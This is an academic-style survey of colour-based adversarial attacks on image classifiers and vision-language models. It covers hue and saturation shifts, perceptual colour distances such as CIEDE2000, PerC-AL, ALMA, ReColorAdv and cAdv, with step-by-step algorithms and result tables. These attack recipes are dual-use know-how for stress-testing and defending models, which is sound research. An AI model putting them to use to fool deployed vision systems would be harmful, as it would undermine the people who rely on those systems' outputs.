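Step 3 approximates the minimisation by gradually widening the range of saturation shifts. The first trial changes only the hue, and an image that fools the model within 100 trials has had its saturation moved by less than 0.1. This doesn't guarantee the smallest possible saturation shift, but it allows large shifts only after earlier trials have failed. Hosseini and Poovendran sought small shifts because extreme saturation looks unnatural, either washed out or garish. Small shifts also help keep the object visible. In the formulas, pure blue and white both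 have a value of 1, so removing all saturation turns both white, and a white aeroplane against a pure blue sky would disappear. Raising saturation also tints white areas.

The program draws hue shifts at random and accepts the first image that fools the model, however large the shift. Half of all draws shift the hue by more than 90°, so a red car may come out cyan even if orange would have fooled the model just as well.

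### Why people should still name the same object

Hosseini and Poovendran justify the attack with the *shape bias*, the human tendency to name things by their shape, citing research by Landau, Smith and Jones on early word learning. If people rely on shape, they should still call a blue frog a frog, and so should a good classifier. Hosseini and Poovendran add that networks trained on ImageNet also show a shape bias, which would suggest that recolouring causes them few errors.

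Hosseini and Poovendran first describe the shape bias as a preference for shape over properties such as size or texture, and only later apply it to colour. Their argument suits CIFAR-10 well because its ten classes are animals and vehicles, none of which has a defining colour. But in a dataset that separated lemons from limes, a hue shift could change the correct label. The shape bias also concerns how people name objects, so they may still notice that a frog is blue or find the picture unnatural.

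The paper includes no study with human participants. Hosseini and Poovendran looked at their sample images and judged the original object recognisable in all of them. They also write that the perturbation "is not visible", meaning that the image is smooth and free of noise, but a viewer with both versions side by side would see the difference at once. Fazlija and colleagues later used human raters to test whether someone who sees only the recoloured version would suspect an edit.

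### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments used three classifiers. The first was VGG16, a standard network with ordinary training. The second was the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 8/255. For the third, Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 network on original images together with randomly colour-shifted ones. The last column follows from the two accuracies:

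| Network | Accuracy on untouched images | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 94% |
| L∞ adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% | 90% |
| VGG16 trained with shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% | 23% |

The success rates are minimums because the attack may correct some of the model's original mistakes by accident, and those images then count towards the accuracy under attack. (For the L∞-trained network, the introduction to the paper gives 8.6% instead of the 8.4% in its results table.)

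Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection against shifts in hue and saturation. The L∞-trained network kept 45.8% accuracy when attackers could change each of the 3,072 colour values by up to 8/255, but only 8.4% when they could choose just two numbers, the hue shift and the saturation shift, without that limit. Hosseini and Poovendran included this network to check whether their method was simply adding noise, and the result suggests it was not.

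Most individual recolourings don't fool even the ordinary VGG16. A single random hue shift, with saturation unchanged, fooled it on just over 14% of images, while a search of up to 1,000 recolourings per image raised the figure to 94%. If every shift had a 14% chance of working on every image, 19 attempts would have been enough to reach 94%, and almost no image would have resisted all 1,000. About 6% did, so some images are much easier to attack than others.

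The attack is weaker when it has to produce a particular wrong label. Targeted attacks on VGG16 succeeded 35.4% of the time on images that the network had classified correctly, so the search could produce about three of the nine wrong labels for the average image. The network classified one sample photograph of a ship as an automobile, a bird or a horse, depending on the shift. The success rate is still high for a method that adjusts only two numbers.

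The network trained with shifted images kept 69.1% accuracy, which suggests that much of the ordinary VGG16 network's weakness comes from never having seen oddly coloured objects. The training used random shifts over the full range of hue and saturation rather than searching for the most damaging ones, so it took less computation than adversarial training. The network trained this way scored 3.7 points lower on untouched images than the ordinary one. Hosseini and Poovendran caution that it may have learned to tolerate this one kind of change without learning more about what the objects are. They expect other attacks that preserve the object to succeed against it.

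These results come from images of 32 by 32 pixels, which show little detail of an object's shape. A network that classifies such small images may rely on colour more than one that classifies full-sized photographs, so the 94% figure may not hold for larger images.

### Following the gradient in HSV

Random search uses no information from inside the model. An attacker with white-box access could follow the gradient instead, but this is difficult with hue, which can change sharply between near-grey colours. The pixels (128, 127, 127) and (127, 128, 127) both look grey, yet the formula gives them hues of 0° and 120°. The formula's slope also grows without limit as a colour approaches grey, because $V-m$ is in the denominator. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which describes a gradient-based recolouring attack, reports difficulties in HSV for this reason and uses a smoother approximation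 of HSV instead.

An attack that adjusts only the hue and saturation shifts can avoid the problem by converting the picture to HSV once. The gradient then only has to pass through the conversion back to RGB, which has no jumps. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) describes a white-box version that updates these shifts by gradient descent, and treats brightness, contrast and rotation the same way.

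*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on S Channel of HSV Colorspace* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses HSV for the opposite purpose, to make changes as small as possible. Its attack, SPGD, adapts projected gradient descent to the saturation channel. At each step it computes the model's gradient with respect to saturation, adds this to the saturation channel, combines the result with the unchanged hue and value, and converts the image back to RGB. It stops once the model gives a wrong answer.

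SPGD can change the saturation of each pixel separately, so it has 1,024 numbers to adjust in a 32-by-32 image, while the colour-shift attack has two. Unlike that attack, it can't turn orange into green. Raising the saturation of the orange pixel from 0.75 to 0.80 changes it from (200, 100, 50) to about (200, 93, 40). The largest channel stays the same, the smallest changes by the HSV value times the change in saturation, and the middle one changes by less. The L∞ change is 0.04, compared with 0.59 for the hue shift.

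Zhu and colleagues report that SPGD kept a high success rate with the smallest pixel changes of the attacks they compared. They also rank it first for structural similarity, imperceptibility, number of steps and running time. The structural similarity ranking only weakly supports the word "imperceptible" in their title, since images that look different to people can also score high on that measure. Changing saturation also changes luminance. If the orange pixel's saturation falls from 0.75 to 0.5, its luminance rises from 0.22 to 0.30, so uneven changes in saturation can make brightness as well as colour look uneven.

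### Hue shifts and vision-language models

Many newer systems answer questions about a picture in words instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how recolouring affects 32 of these vision-language models. They took 493 pictures, each with a multiple-choice question whose answer doesn't depend on colour. They made nine recoloured versions of each picture by shifting the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in one of three regions: the whole image, only the object the question was about, or the largest area unrelated to it. Human experts removed pictures whose changes looked unnatural or were too slight to matter, a check that Hosseini and Poovendran had not made with outside viewers.

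A model passed on a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine recoloured versions:

| Model | Pictures passed |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 69.9% |
| Gemini-2-flash | 70.7% |
| Gemini-2-flash, reasoning step by step | 73.6% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% |

Larger models generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between size and score, but there were exceptions. InternVL2 scored 78.7% with 40 billion parameters and only 68.6% with 76 billion. Liang and colleagues were surprised that GPT-4o improved when it reasoned step by step, because the question stayed the same and only the colours changed. They suggest that reasoning makes a model more confident in the correct answer.

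The scores may overstate how fragile the models are. A model fails a picture if it gets one of ten answers wrong, including the answer for the original. If errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each version would pass only 46% of pictures, which is about GPT-4o's score. Some failures may also have nothing to do with colour, because a model can answer a hard question differently when asked it again. A benefit from step-by-step reasoning would also fit that explanation.

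The test was lenient in that Liang and colleagues chose the nine versions in advance and did not search for the colours most likely to mislead each model. One random hue shift fooled VGG16 on about 14% of images, but a search of up to 1,000 trials fooled it on 94%. An attacker who could query a vision-language model that many times might well find errors that three fixed angles miss, including on pictures that the model passed.

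## What changes when colour difference is measured as people perceive it?

Degrees of hue predict visible change poorly, and steps of red, green and blue are not much better. Colour scientists were working on this problem long before anyone attacked a classifier, because makers of paint, ink and cloth need to know whether customers will notice that two batches differ. Attack designers now use two of their tools. The first is a kind of colour space in which straight-line distance roughly matches perceived difference, and the second is CIEDE2000, a formula that corrects such distances where the match is poor.

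### CIELAB and CIELUV

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE, after its French name) introduced CIELAB and CIELUV in 1976. Both describe a colour by three coordinates. They share the first, L\*, which is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white). In CIELAB, a\* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b\* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Greys have zero for both. A colour's distance from grey is its *chroma*, or colourfulness, and its direction from grey is its hue. CIELUV has similar axes, u\* and v\*, that are calculated differently.

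Converting a pixel to CIELAB takes three steps. The first undoes the way image files store light, using the same correction as for relative luminance. The second mixes the corrected numbers into three quantities called X, Y and Z:

$$\begin{aligned} X &= 0.4124\,R_{\text{lin}} + 0.3576\,G_{\text{lin}} + 0.1805\,B_{\text{lin}}\\ Y &= 0.2126\,R_{\text{lin}} + 0.7152\,G_{\text{lin}} + 0.0722\,B_{\text{lin}}\\ Z &= 0.0193\,R_{\text{lin}} + 0.1192\,G_{\text{lin}} + 0.9505\,B_{\text{lin}} \end{aligned}$$

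Y is the relative luminance, and Z responds mostly to blue. The third step divides each quantity by its value for white (marked $n$) and compares cube roots:

$$L^* = 116\,f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right) - 16, \quad a^* = 500\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{X}{X_n}\right) - f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right)\right], \quad b^* = 200\left[f\!\left(\tfrac{Y}{Y_n}\right) - f\!\left(\tfrac{Z}{Z_n}\right)\right].$$

Here $f(t)$ is the cube root of $t$, except when $t$ is below about 0.009, where $f$ is a straight line. The simple CIELAB distance between two colours is the Euclidean distance between their coordinates.

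Suppose an attacker adds 20 to the blue channel of two pixels, one mid-grey and one pure green. Every pixel norm gives both changes the same size. One colour value has changed (L0), and L2 and L∞ are both 20/255, or 0.078. The CIELAB distances are very different:

| | Grey, before | Grey, after | Green, before | Green, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 128, 128, 128 | 128, 128, 148 | 0, 255, 0 | 0, 255, 20 |
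| Corrected blue | 0.216 | 0.296 | 0 | 0.007 |
| X/Xₙ | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.376 | 0.378 |
| Y/Yₙ | 0.216 | 0.222 | 0.715 | 0.716 |
| Z/Zₙ | 0.216 | 0.286 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| L\* | 53.6 | 54.2 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| a\* | 0 | 4.2 | −86.2 | −85.9 |
| b\* | 0 | −10.7 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

The distance is √(0.6² + 4.2² + 10.7²), or about 11.5, for the grey pixel. It is about 1.7 for the green pixel, nearly all of it in b\*.

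Part of the gap arises because of how files store light. Raising blue by 20 steps from 128 adds more than ten times as much blue light as raising it by 20 steps from 0. But a black pixel also starts at 0 blue, and the same 20 steps move it by 9.3 units. The strong green light matters too, because it already contributes to Z. A cube root rises more slowly as its input grows, so a little extra blue makes hardly any difference.

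Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, used perceptual colour distance in a one-step attack. The attack takes the single gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues in CIELAB, so every pixel may move the same distance $\alpha$ in that space, in whichever direction raises the loss most. On a photograph of a dog on grass, it mostly changed the red and blue of the grass and left the dominant green alone, because changes to the weaker channels produce less CIELAB distance. Changes made by the ordinary gradient step did not show this pattern.

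### What CIEDE2000 corrects

CIELAB is only roughly uniform. In particular, it exaggerates differences between strong colours, so two vivid greens several units apart can look more alike than two greys the same distance apart. CIEDE2000 starts from the differences in lightness, chroma and hue, and divides each by a weight that depends on the colours:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}.$$

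The weights come from large studies of human colour judgements. The last term, with $R_T$, deals with blues, where CIELAB fits perception badly, and the primes mark an adjustment for colours close to grey. (The full formula has three more constants, which users normally set to 1.)

CIEDE2000 corrects for chroma with a weight of 1 plus 0.045 times the average chroma of the two colours, which is about 1.3 for the grey pair and 6.4 for the green pair. With all the corrections applied, the grey colours are about 9.7 apart and the green colours about 0.4. The change to grey is therefore more than twenty times as large as the change to green, compared with nearly seven times in CIELAB.

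*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual interpretation of these values. People can't see a difference below 1, see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and see one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Above 10, they consider the colours different. By this interpretation, people would see the change to the grey pixel but not the change to the green one.

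CIEDE2000 compares one colour with another, so its thresholds apply to two patches of plain colour. Scoring a whole photograph requires combining the scores of its pixels, and the thresholds don't carry over to the total. The formula also ignores neighbouring pixels. If every pixel in a flat blue sky shifts by 2 units in the same direction, the sky becomes a slightly different blue, but if the pixels shift by 2 units in alternating directions, it becomes speckled. The formula gives the same pixel scores in both cases.

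### Attacks that minimise the perceived distance

As far as Zhao, Liu and Larson knew, their 2019 paper, *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, was the first to optimise an attack directly for a perceptual colour distance. They illustrate the idea by adding random noise of up to 15 steps to a small patch of vivid green, RGB (15, 240, 15). The noise is visible in the green channel, but the same noise is invisible in the blue channel. Distances in CIELAB reflect this, since lowering the green by 15 moves the colour about 7 units, while raising the blue by 15 moves it only about 2. An attack that exploits such differences can make larger RGB changes without making them more visible.

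Their score for an image, which they call $C_2$, squares the CIEDE2000 difference at every pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Their first attack, PerC-C&W, puts this score into the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which normally minimises the L2 length of the change:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|\Delta E_{00}(x, x')\|_2 + \lambda\, g(x'), \qquad g(x') = \max\!\big(Z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\big).$$

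$Z(x')_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$, before it converts scores to probabilities, and $y$ is the correct class. The term $g$ falls as the highest-scoring wrong class gains on the correct one, and stops falling once the wrong class leads by $\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ produces a more confident mistake. The right weight $\lambda$ varies a lot from image to image, so the program has to repeat the whole search with different values.

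The second attack, PerC-AL, avoids the weight by pursuing one aim at a time:

1. Start from the original image with no change.
2. If the classifier still gives the correct label, take a step that raises its loss.
3. If the classifier is already wrong, take a step that lowers the colour distance instead.
4. Round the result to valid pixel values and go back to step 2, until the set number of steps is used up.
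5. Return the image with the smallest colour distance among those that fooled the classifier.

The image crosses back and forth between right and wrong labels, and each crossing is a chance to find a closer image that still fools the model. (For a targeted attack, step 2 moves towards the chosen label, and step 3 applies once the classifier gives it.)

Zhao and colleagues attacked Inception V3 on 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, with a particular wrong label as the target each time. They compared their attacks with three others: I-FGSM, a repeated gradient attack that keeps the largest single change small; C&W, the original attack by Carlini and Wagner; and DDN, a faster search for a small L2 distance. All five succeeded on every image. These are the average distortions with the longest search that they tried for each attack:

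| Attack | L2 | L∞, in steps of 255 | Colour distance $C_2$ | Per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 2.51 | 1.59 | 317.96 | 1.06 |
| C&W | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 | 0.38 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 | 0.23 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 | 0.37 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 | 0.19 |

The last column shows $C_2$ divided by 299, the square root of the number of pixels. This is the difference each pixel would have if the change were spread evenly.

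PerC-AL roughly halved the colour distance compared with DDN, although its L2 distance was 38% larger and its largest single change was more than twice as large. PerC-C&W shows the same pattern against C&W. Zhao and colleagues report in their supplement that when any wrong label counted as a success, all the changes were smaller but the order was the same. $C_2$ was 26.62 for PerC-AL and 46.51 for DDN. An attack can therefore keep perceived colour differences small without a tight pixel norm.

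It's less clear how much harder the changes are to see. An attack should score well on the measure it minimises, and Zhao and colleagues judged visibility from sample images and ran no study with viewers. If the C&W and DDN changes were spread evenly, they too would be well below 1 unit per pixel, and nobody should notice them. But changes are rarely spread evenly, and a $C_2$ of 57 could also come from about 33 pixels that each differ by 10 units. Zhao and colleagues expect little visible benefit when the changes are small, and see more when the attack has to make the model confidently wrong. At $\kappa = 40$, $C_2$ was 115.17 for PerC-AL and 136.22 for PerC-C&W, against about 240 for C&W and DDN, and the PerC images looked better in the paper's examples.

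Larger RGB changes might also help an image fool other models. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 767 photographs that Inception V3 and three other networks all classified correctly. The percentages give the share of confident attacks ($\kappa = 40$) that also fooled the other network:

| Attack | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 6.3% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| C&W | 3.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
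| DDN | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| PerC-C&W | 4.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| PerC-AL | 4.3% | 7.2% | 2.4% |

The perceptual attacks transferred slightly better than C&W and DDN. PerC-AL beat DDN by about 11 images on VGG-16 and did not beat it on ResNet-152. More than nine in ten images from either method failed to transfer. I-FGSM transferred best because it changes nearly every pixel, but its images looked the worst. The perceptual attacks also survived JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels better than C&W and DDN, and I-FGSM again did best.

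Smooth areas of weak colour remain a problem, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. An overcast sky or a concrete wall is close to grey, so 20 extra steps of blue are easy to see, and it has no texture to hide them. They tried making PerC-AL account for texture by giving less weight to colour differences where neighbouring pixels already vary, which moved the attack's changes from smooth areas into busy ones. This helps when a picture has busy areas, but neither colour nor texture does much to hide a change on a grey wall.

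### How small can the colour change be?

The distances that Zhao and colleagues report have a more basic problem, because Rony and colleagues found mistakes in how the PerC-AL code computes CIEDE2000. The code didn't reproduce the test values that colour scientists publish for checking such programs, and it produced wrong distances and gradients. PerC-AL had therefore been minimising something other than CIEDE2000. If the same code also measured the results, the $C_2$ figures above are unreliable too, though the RGB norms and success rates don't depend on it.

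A later paper, *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022), also reports a lower colour distance for PerC-AL (90.62) than for C&W (152.51) on ImageNet. This comparison may not be independent, because the paper uses the measure from the PerC-AL work and may also use its code. The paper's own attack, which alters fine detail and has no colour term, scored 124.32, so an attack can lower the colour distance somewhat without being designed to.

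Rony and colleagues wrote their own attack, ALMA, which looks for the smallest change under almost any distance, including CIEDE2000. Like PerC-C&W, it minimises the distance plus a penalty for images that the classifier still gets right. The difference is that it adjusts the penalty at every step, raising it while the label stays correct and lowering it once the label flips. One run is then enough, where C&W needs a series of them. These are the median distances on CIFAR-10 for three networks, with up to 1,000 steps per run:

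| Attack | Ordinary network | L∞-trained network | L2-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerC-AL | 0.72 | 5.82 | 4.83 |
| C&W with CIEDE2000 | 0.23 | 2.12 | 1.63 |
| ALMA | 0.14 | 2.08 | 1.58 |

With a correct formula, the smallest colour change that fools a network is far smaller than PerC-AL suggested. Even C&W with CIEDE2000 in place of L2, which is PerC-C&W in all but name, found changes about a third the size of those from PerC-AL. ALMA did slightly better still with a fraction of the computing. On ImageNet, the typical distance was 0.63 for ALMA and 3.42 for PerC-AL. (These numbers are on a different scale from the $C_2$ values in the earlier table, so only comparisons among them mean anything.)

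Adversarial training against pixel norms helped against ALMA, which needed about 15 times as much colour change to fool the L∞-trained network as to fool the ordinary one. But L∞ training gave almost no protection against the HSV colour-shift attack. This is probably because a minimal attack under CIEDE2000 still makes small, separate changes to individual pixels, much like the changes used in training, whereas a hue shift is a large change that follows the objects in the picture.

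### One function for all the colours

A recolouring can also be modest. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Cassidy Laidlaw and Soheil Feizi describe ReColorAdv, which applies one function $f$ to the colour of every pixel:

$$(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\to\; (f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

Two pixels of the same colour always get the same new colour. The HSV colour-shift attack is a special case, in which $f$ adds one fixed amount to every hue and another to every saturation. ReColorAdv allows a far more flexible function, which can make reds slightly lighter and greens slightly bluer, for example, but can't move any colour very far.

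To store such a function, the program lays a grid of points through the colour space, 16 levels of lightness by 32 by 32 in the other two directions, and records a new colour for each point. A colour between grid points gets a weighted average of the new colours at the eight surrounding corners. Two rules keep the changes modest. A fixed bound limits how far each grid point may move along each axis. A smoothness term discourages neighbouring grid points from moving in different ways, so if greens become lighter, yellowish greens should too. With $G$ for the grid and $N(g)$ for the neighbours of a point $g$, the task is

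$$\min_f \; L_{\text{adv}}(f, x) + \lambda \sum_{g \in G}\; \sum_{h \in N(g)} \big\| (f(g) - g) - (f(h) - h) \big\|_2,$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls as a wrong class overtakes the correct one. The program solves it by projected gradient descent, which adjusts the grid points instead of the pixels.

Changing all pixels of the same colour in the same way helps to hide the change because it creates no new edges. A wall that was one shade of cream is still one shade afterwards, with no speckles or blotches. Shadows stay darker than the surfaces around them, and the outlines of objects stay where they were. A viewer without the original has nothing to compare the new shade with. The panda experiment by Sen and colleagues is consistent with this, since people noticed a change to part of the picture sooner than the same change to all of it.

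Smoothness matters as much as equality, because hardly any two pixels in a real photograph have exactly the same colour. The grid has 16,384 points with three coordinates each, far more numbers than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, so without the smoothness term $f$ could treat many pixels almost independently. Laidlaw and Feizi had this problem when they used more levels of lightness. The attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple, so they chose the coarser 16 levels.

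Laidlaw and Feizi tried several colour spaces and chose CIELUV for the look of the results. RGB distances follow perception poorly, and RGB mixes lightness with colour, so a program can't limit the two separately. In one example, the RGB version left bright green patches that the CIELUV version avoided. HSV isn't perceptually accurate either, and its values jump abruptly, which makes gradients hard to use. In a comparison on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a smoothed form of HSV lowered accuracy the most, from 92.3% to 2.1%, compared with 4.4% for CIELUV and 8.2% for RGB.

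Laidlaw and Feizi set the bound in CIELUV at 0.06 on axes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which allows a change of 6 units in lightness. They give the limit for the two colour axes as 3 units, but under their own scaling 0.06 equals 12. Even with the 3-unit limit, a colour can move by about 7 units in total, a difference that would normally be visible at a glance between two patches side by side. They call the changes imperceptible but did not test them on viewers. The bound makes it plausible that someone who sees only the altered picture will suspect nothing, but it does not make the two pictures indistinguishable side by side.

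### Combining recolouring with other attacks

Laidlaw and Feizi also combined ReColorAdv with ordinary pixel changes, and they prove that the combination can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. For example, suppose two grey pixels have brightness 0.5 and 0.8, one attack may change each pixel by up to 0.03, and another may darken or lighten the whole image by up to 10%. Darkening by 10% gives 0.45 and 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the first pixel gives 0.48 and 0.72. Pixel changes alone can't produce this result because the second pixel has moved by 0.08, and darkening alone can't because it would reduce both pixels by the same percentage, while here the first has lost 4% of its brightness and the second 10%.

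They tested the combinations on CIFAR-10 with three ingredients: ReColorAdv ("colour"), L∞ changes of up to 8/255 ("pixels"), and stAdv, an attack that bends the image locally ("warp"). They trained a network against each attack and each combination, and then attacked every network in every way. TRADES, in the last row, is a different training method aimed at pixel changes. The numbers are accuracies in per cent:

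| Trained against | No attack | Colour | Pixels | Warp | Colour + pixels | Colour + warp | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Colour | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Pixels | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| Warp | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| All three | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
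| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 5.7 |

Combined attacks lowered accuracy much more than single ones. The pixel-trained network kept 50.6% accuracy under recolouring and 30.6% under pixel changes, but only 8.9% when the attacker could use both. TRADES was the best defence in nearly every test, but all three attacks together still reduced its accuracy to 5.7%.

The network trained against pixel changes resisted recolouring slightly better than the network trained against recolouring did. But the colour-trained network kept only 5.7% accuracy under pixel changes. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that some resistance carries over because both attacks change the colours of pixels in place, whereas a warp moves them. The size of the changes probably matters too. ReColorAdv has to stay within a few units of the original colour, while the hue shifts that defeated an L∞-trained network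 had no limit.

The network trained against all three attacks had an accuracy of 3.3% under colour and warp, but 3.6% when the attacker could also change pixels. An extra option can't make the true worst case milder, so the search must have missed some images that fool the network. With 100 search steps instead of 300, the 3.6% would have been 8.8%. The upper bounds in the table are probably loosest for the combined attacks, which give the search the most to adjust.

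ReColorAdv works even when the colour is removed. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network that first converts every picture to grey, and the attack reduced its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%. The attack's recolouring function can change lightness as well as hue, and changes in lightness remain after the conversion. Much of the attack's strength may therefore come from changing the contrast between light and dark rather than the hue.

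### Separate changes or one shared change

PerC-AL and ReColorAdv both use perceived colour difference, but they hide their changes in different ways. PerC-AL may alter each of the 268,203 colour values in a 299-by-299 photograph separately, but it keeps the difference at each pixel too small to see, aiming for a picture that nobody could tell from the original. ReColorAdv makes differences that would be visible next to the original and relies on their consistency to hide them, so it is better suited to passing as an unedited picture.

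The two designs also have different weaknesses. On a vivid green lawn, PerC-AL can make large changes to the blue channel that nobody sees, but on a grey wall it can change little before people notice, and any visible change looks like noise. ReColorAdv can tint the wall evenly, without adding specks. It has trouble with colours that viewers remember, such as skin, because it applies the same bound to every colour whatever the object, and a small shift in skin colour may look wrong even without the original for comparison.

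Success rates can't show whether PerC-AL or ReColorAdv is the stronger attack, because PerC-AL has no upper limit on distortion and can keep changing the image until the label flips. The informative measure for PerC-AL is how much distortion it needed, while for ReColorAdv, which must stay within a bound, it is how often the attack fails. A fair comparison would need a common measure of visibility. CIEDE2000 can't provide one, because it gives an even tint and a speckled pattern the same score if both change each pixel's colour by the same amount.

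## How do attacks choose colours that suit the objects in a picture?

A uniform hue shift applies the same change to every surface. A 120° shift turns a light skin tone of RGB (220, 170, 140) into a mint green of (140, 220, 170). A wall of the same colour also turns mint green, but a viewer who never saw the original would have no reason to think the wall looked wrong. ReColorAdv avoids green faces by keeping every colour close to the original, so it can hardly change the wall either. Three other attacks allow large changes to the wall while changing the face little or not at all.

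In place of the budget $D(x,x') \le \varepsilon$, these attacks use a rule about which colours look natural. In an idealised form, it says

$$\text{colours of } x' \text{ in region } k \;\in\; P(c_k) \quad \text{for every region } k,$$

where $c_k$ is what the region shows, such as sky or wall, and $P(c_k)$ is the set of colours that look natural on such a thing. The rule puts no limit on the distance from the original colour, so a white wall may turn dark red. Everything then depends on where the attack gets $P$, and on whether a colour that suits walls in general also suits this wall.

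### cAdv: steering a network that colours photographs

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, get their natural colours from a neural network that other researchers had trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network takes the lightness of a picture, a few colour hints and a mask that marks where the hints apply, and fills in a\* and b\* for every pixel. Normally a user supplies the hints. A dab of red on a jumper, for example, tells the network to make the jumper red. In the attack, called cAdv, a program searches for hints that lead to a wrong label:

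$$M^*, X_{ab}^* = \arg\min_{M,\,X_{ab}} \; J\big(F(C(X_L, X_{ab}, M)),\, t\big).$$

$C$ is the colouring network, $X_L$ the lightness, $X_{ab}$ the hints and $M$ the mask. $F$ is the victim model, and $J$ falls as the victim gives more probability to the chosen wrong label $t$. The attack works as follows:

1. Blur the a\* and b\* values of the original slightly and group its pixels into eight clusters of similar colour.
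2. For each pixel, take the probabilities that the colouring network gives to the possible colours, and compute their *entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Average this over each cluster.
3. Copy 50 hints from the original, all from the $k$ clusters with the lowest entropy.
4. Colour the picture, run the victim model on it, and use the gradient to adjust the hints and the mask together.
5. Repeat until the victim gives the label $t$ and its confidence has nearly stopped changing.

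Entropy measures how uncertain the colouring network's prediction is. If the network gives a road a 90% chance of being grey and a 10% chance of being brown, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over eight colours for an umbrella, the entropy is 3 bits. The attack therefore places its starting hints on the road, which keeps the road near grey but lets the umbrella change colour. A larger $k$ spreads the hints over more of the picture and keeps the result closer to the original.

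Bhattad and colleagues also tried retraining the colouring network itself for each attack. This was easier to optimise, but the colours stopped looking realistic. A grey road under a car turned blue when the target label was "tench" (a fish), and the whole picture took on a green tint when the target was "golf cart". They suggest that classifiers associate certain colours with certain classes.

They tested cAdv on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, trying to make each network give a particular wrong label. With $k = 4$ it succeeded on 99.8% of images against ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and on all of them against VGG-19. The HSV colour-shift attack produced the chosen label only 1.2% of the time in their tests. cAdv images made for one of the three networks also worked against another 18% to 31% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for two pixel-based attacks.

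### cAdv's user study

Bhattad and colleagues recruited 598 online workers to judge whether the images looked real. A worker saw an altered image and an unaltered one for three seconds and picked the more realistic. Each attack had 600 pairs, and at least ten workers judged each pair. The preference score is the share of showings in which workers picked the altered image, so 0.5 means they could not tell which was altered. The other columns give the share of images made for ResNet-50 that still fooled a model after JPEG compression, or that fooled an ordinary or an adversarially trained ResNet-152:

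| Attack | After JPEG | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152, adversarially trained | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv, k = 1 | 52.3% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 0.427 |
| cAdv, k = 2 | 46.6% | 17.4% | 19.4% | 0.437 |
| cAdv, k = 4 | 42.6% | 14.1% | 12.5% | 0.473 |
| cAdv, k = 8 | 38.2% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 0.476 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 11.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% | about 0.50 |

Bhattad and colleagues conclude that larger colour changes transfer better and survive defences better, but look slightly less real. The results in the JPEG column fit this conclusion well. Transfer to ResNet-152 fits it only roughly, because it peaks at $k = 2$ rather than at $k = 1$, where the colours are least constrained.

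The preference scores show that the kind of change matters more than how much the pixel values change. With $k = 4$, the average L∞ change was 0.45, and workers still picked the altered image 47% of the time. When Bhattad and colleagues enlarged an ordinary gradient attack to an L∞ change of 0.35, its score fell to 33%.

Workers may have noticed some of the altered images even when the score is just under 0.5. Suppose they spot the altered image in a share $d$ of pairs and guess in the rest, so the score is $(1-d)/2$. A score of 0.473 then means they spotted about 5% of the altered images, and 0.427 means about 15%.

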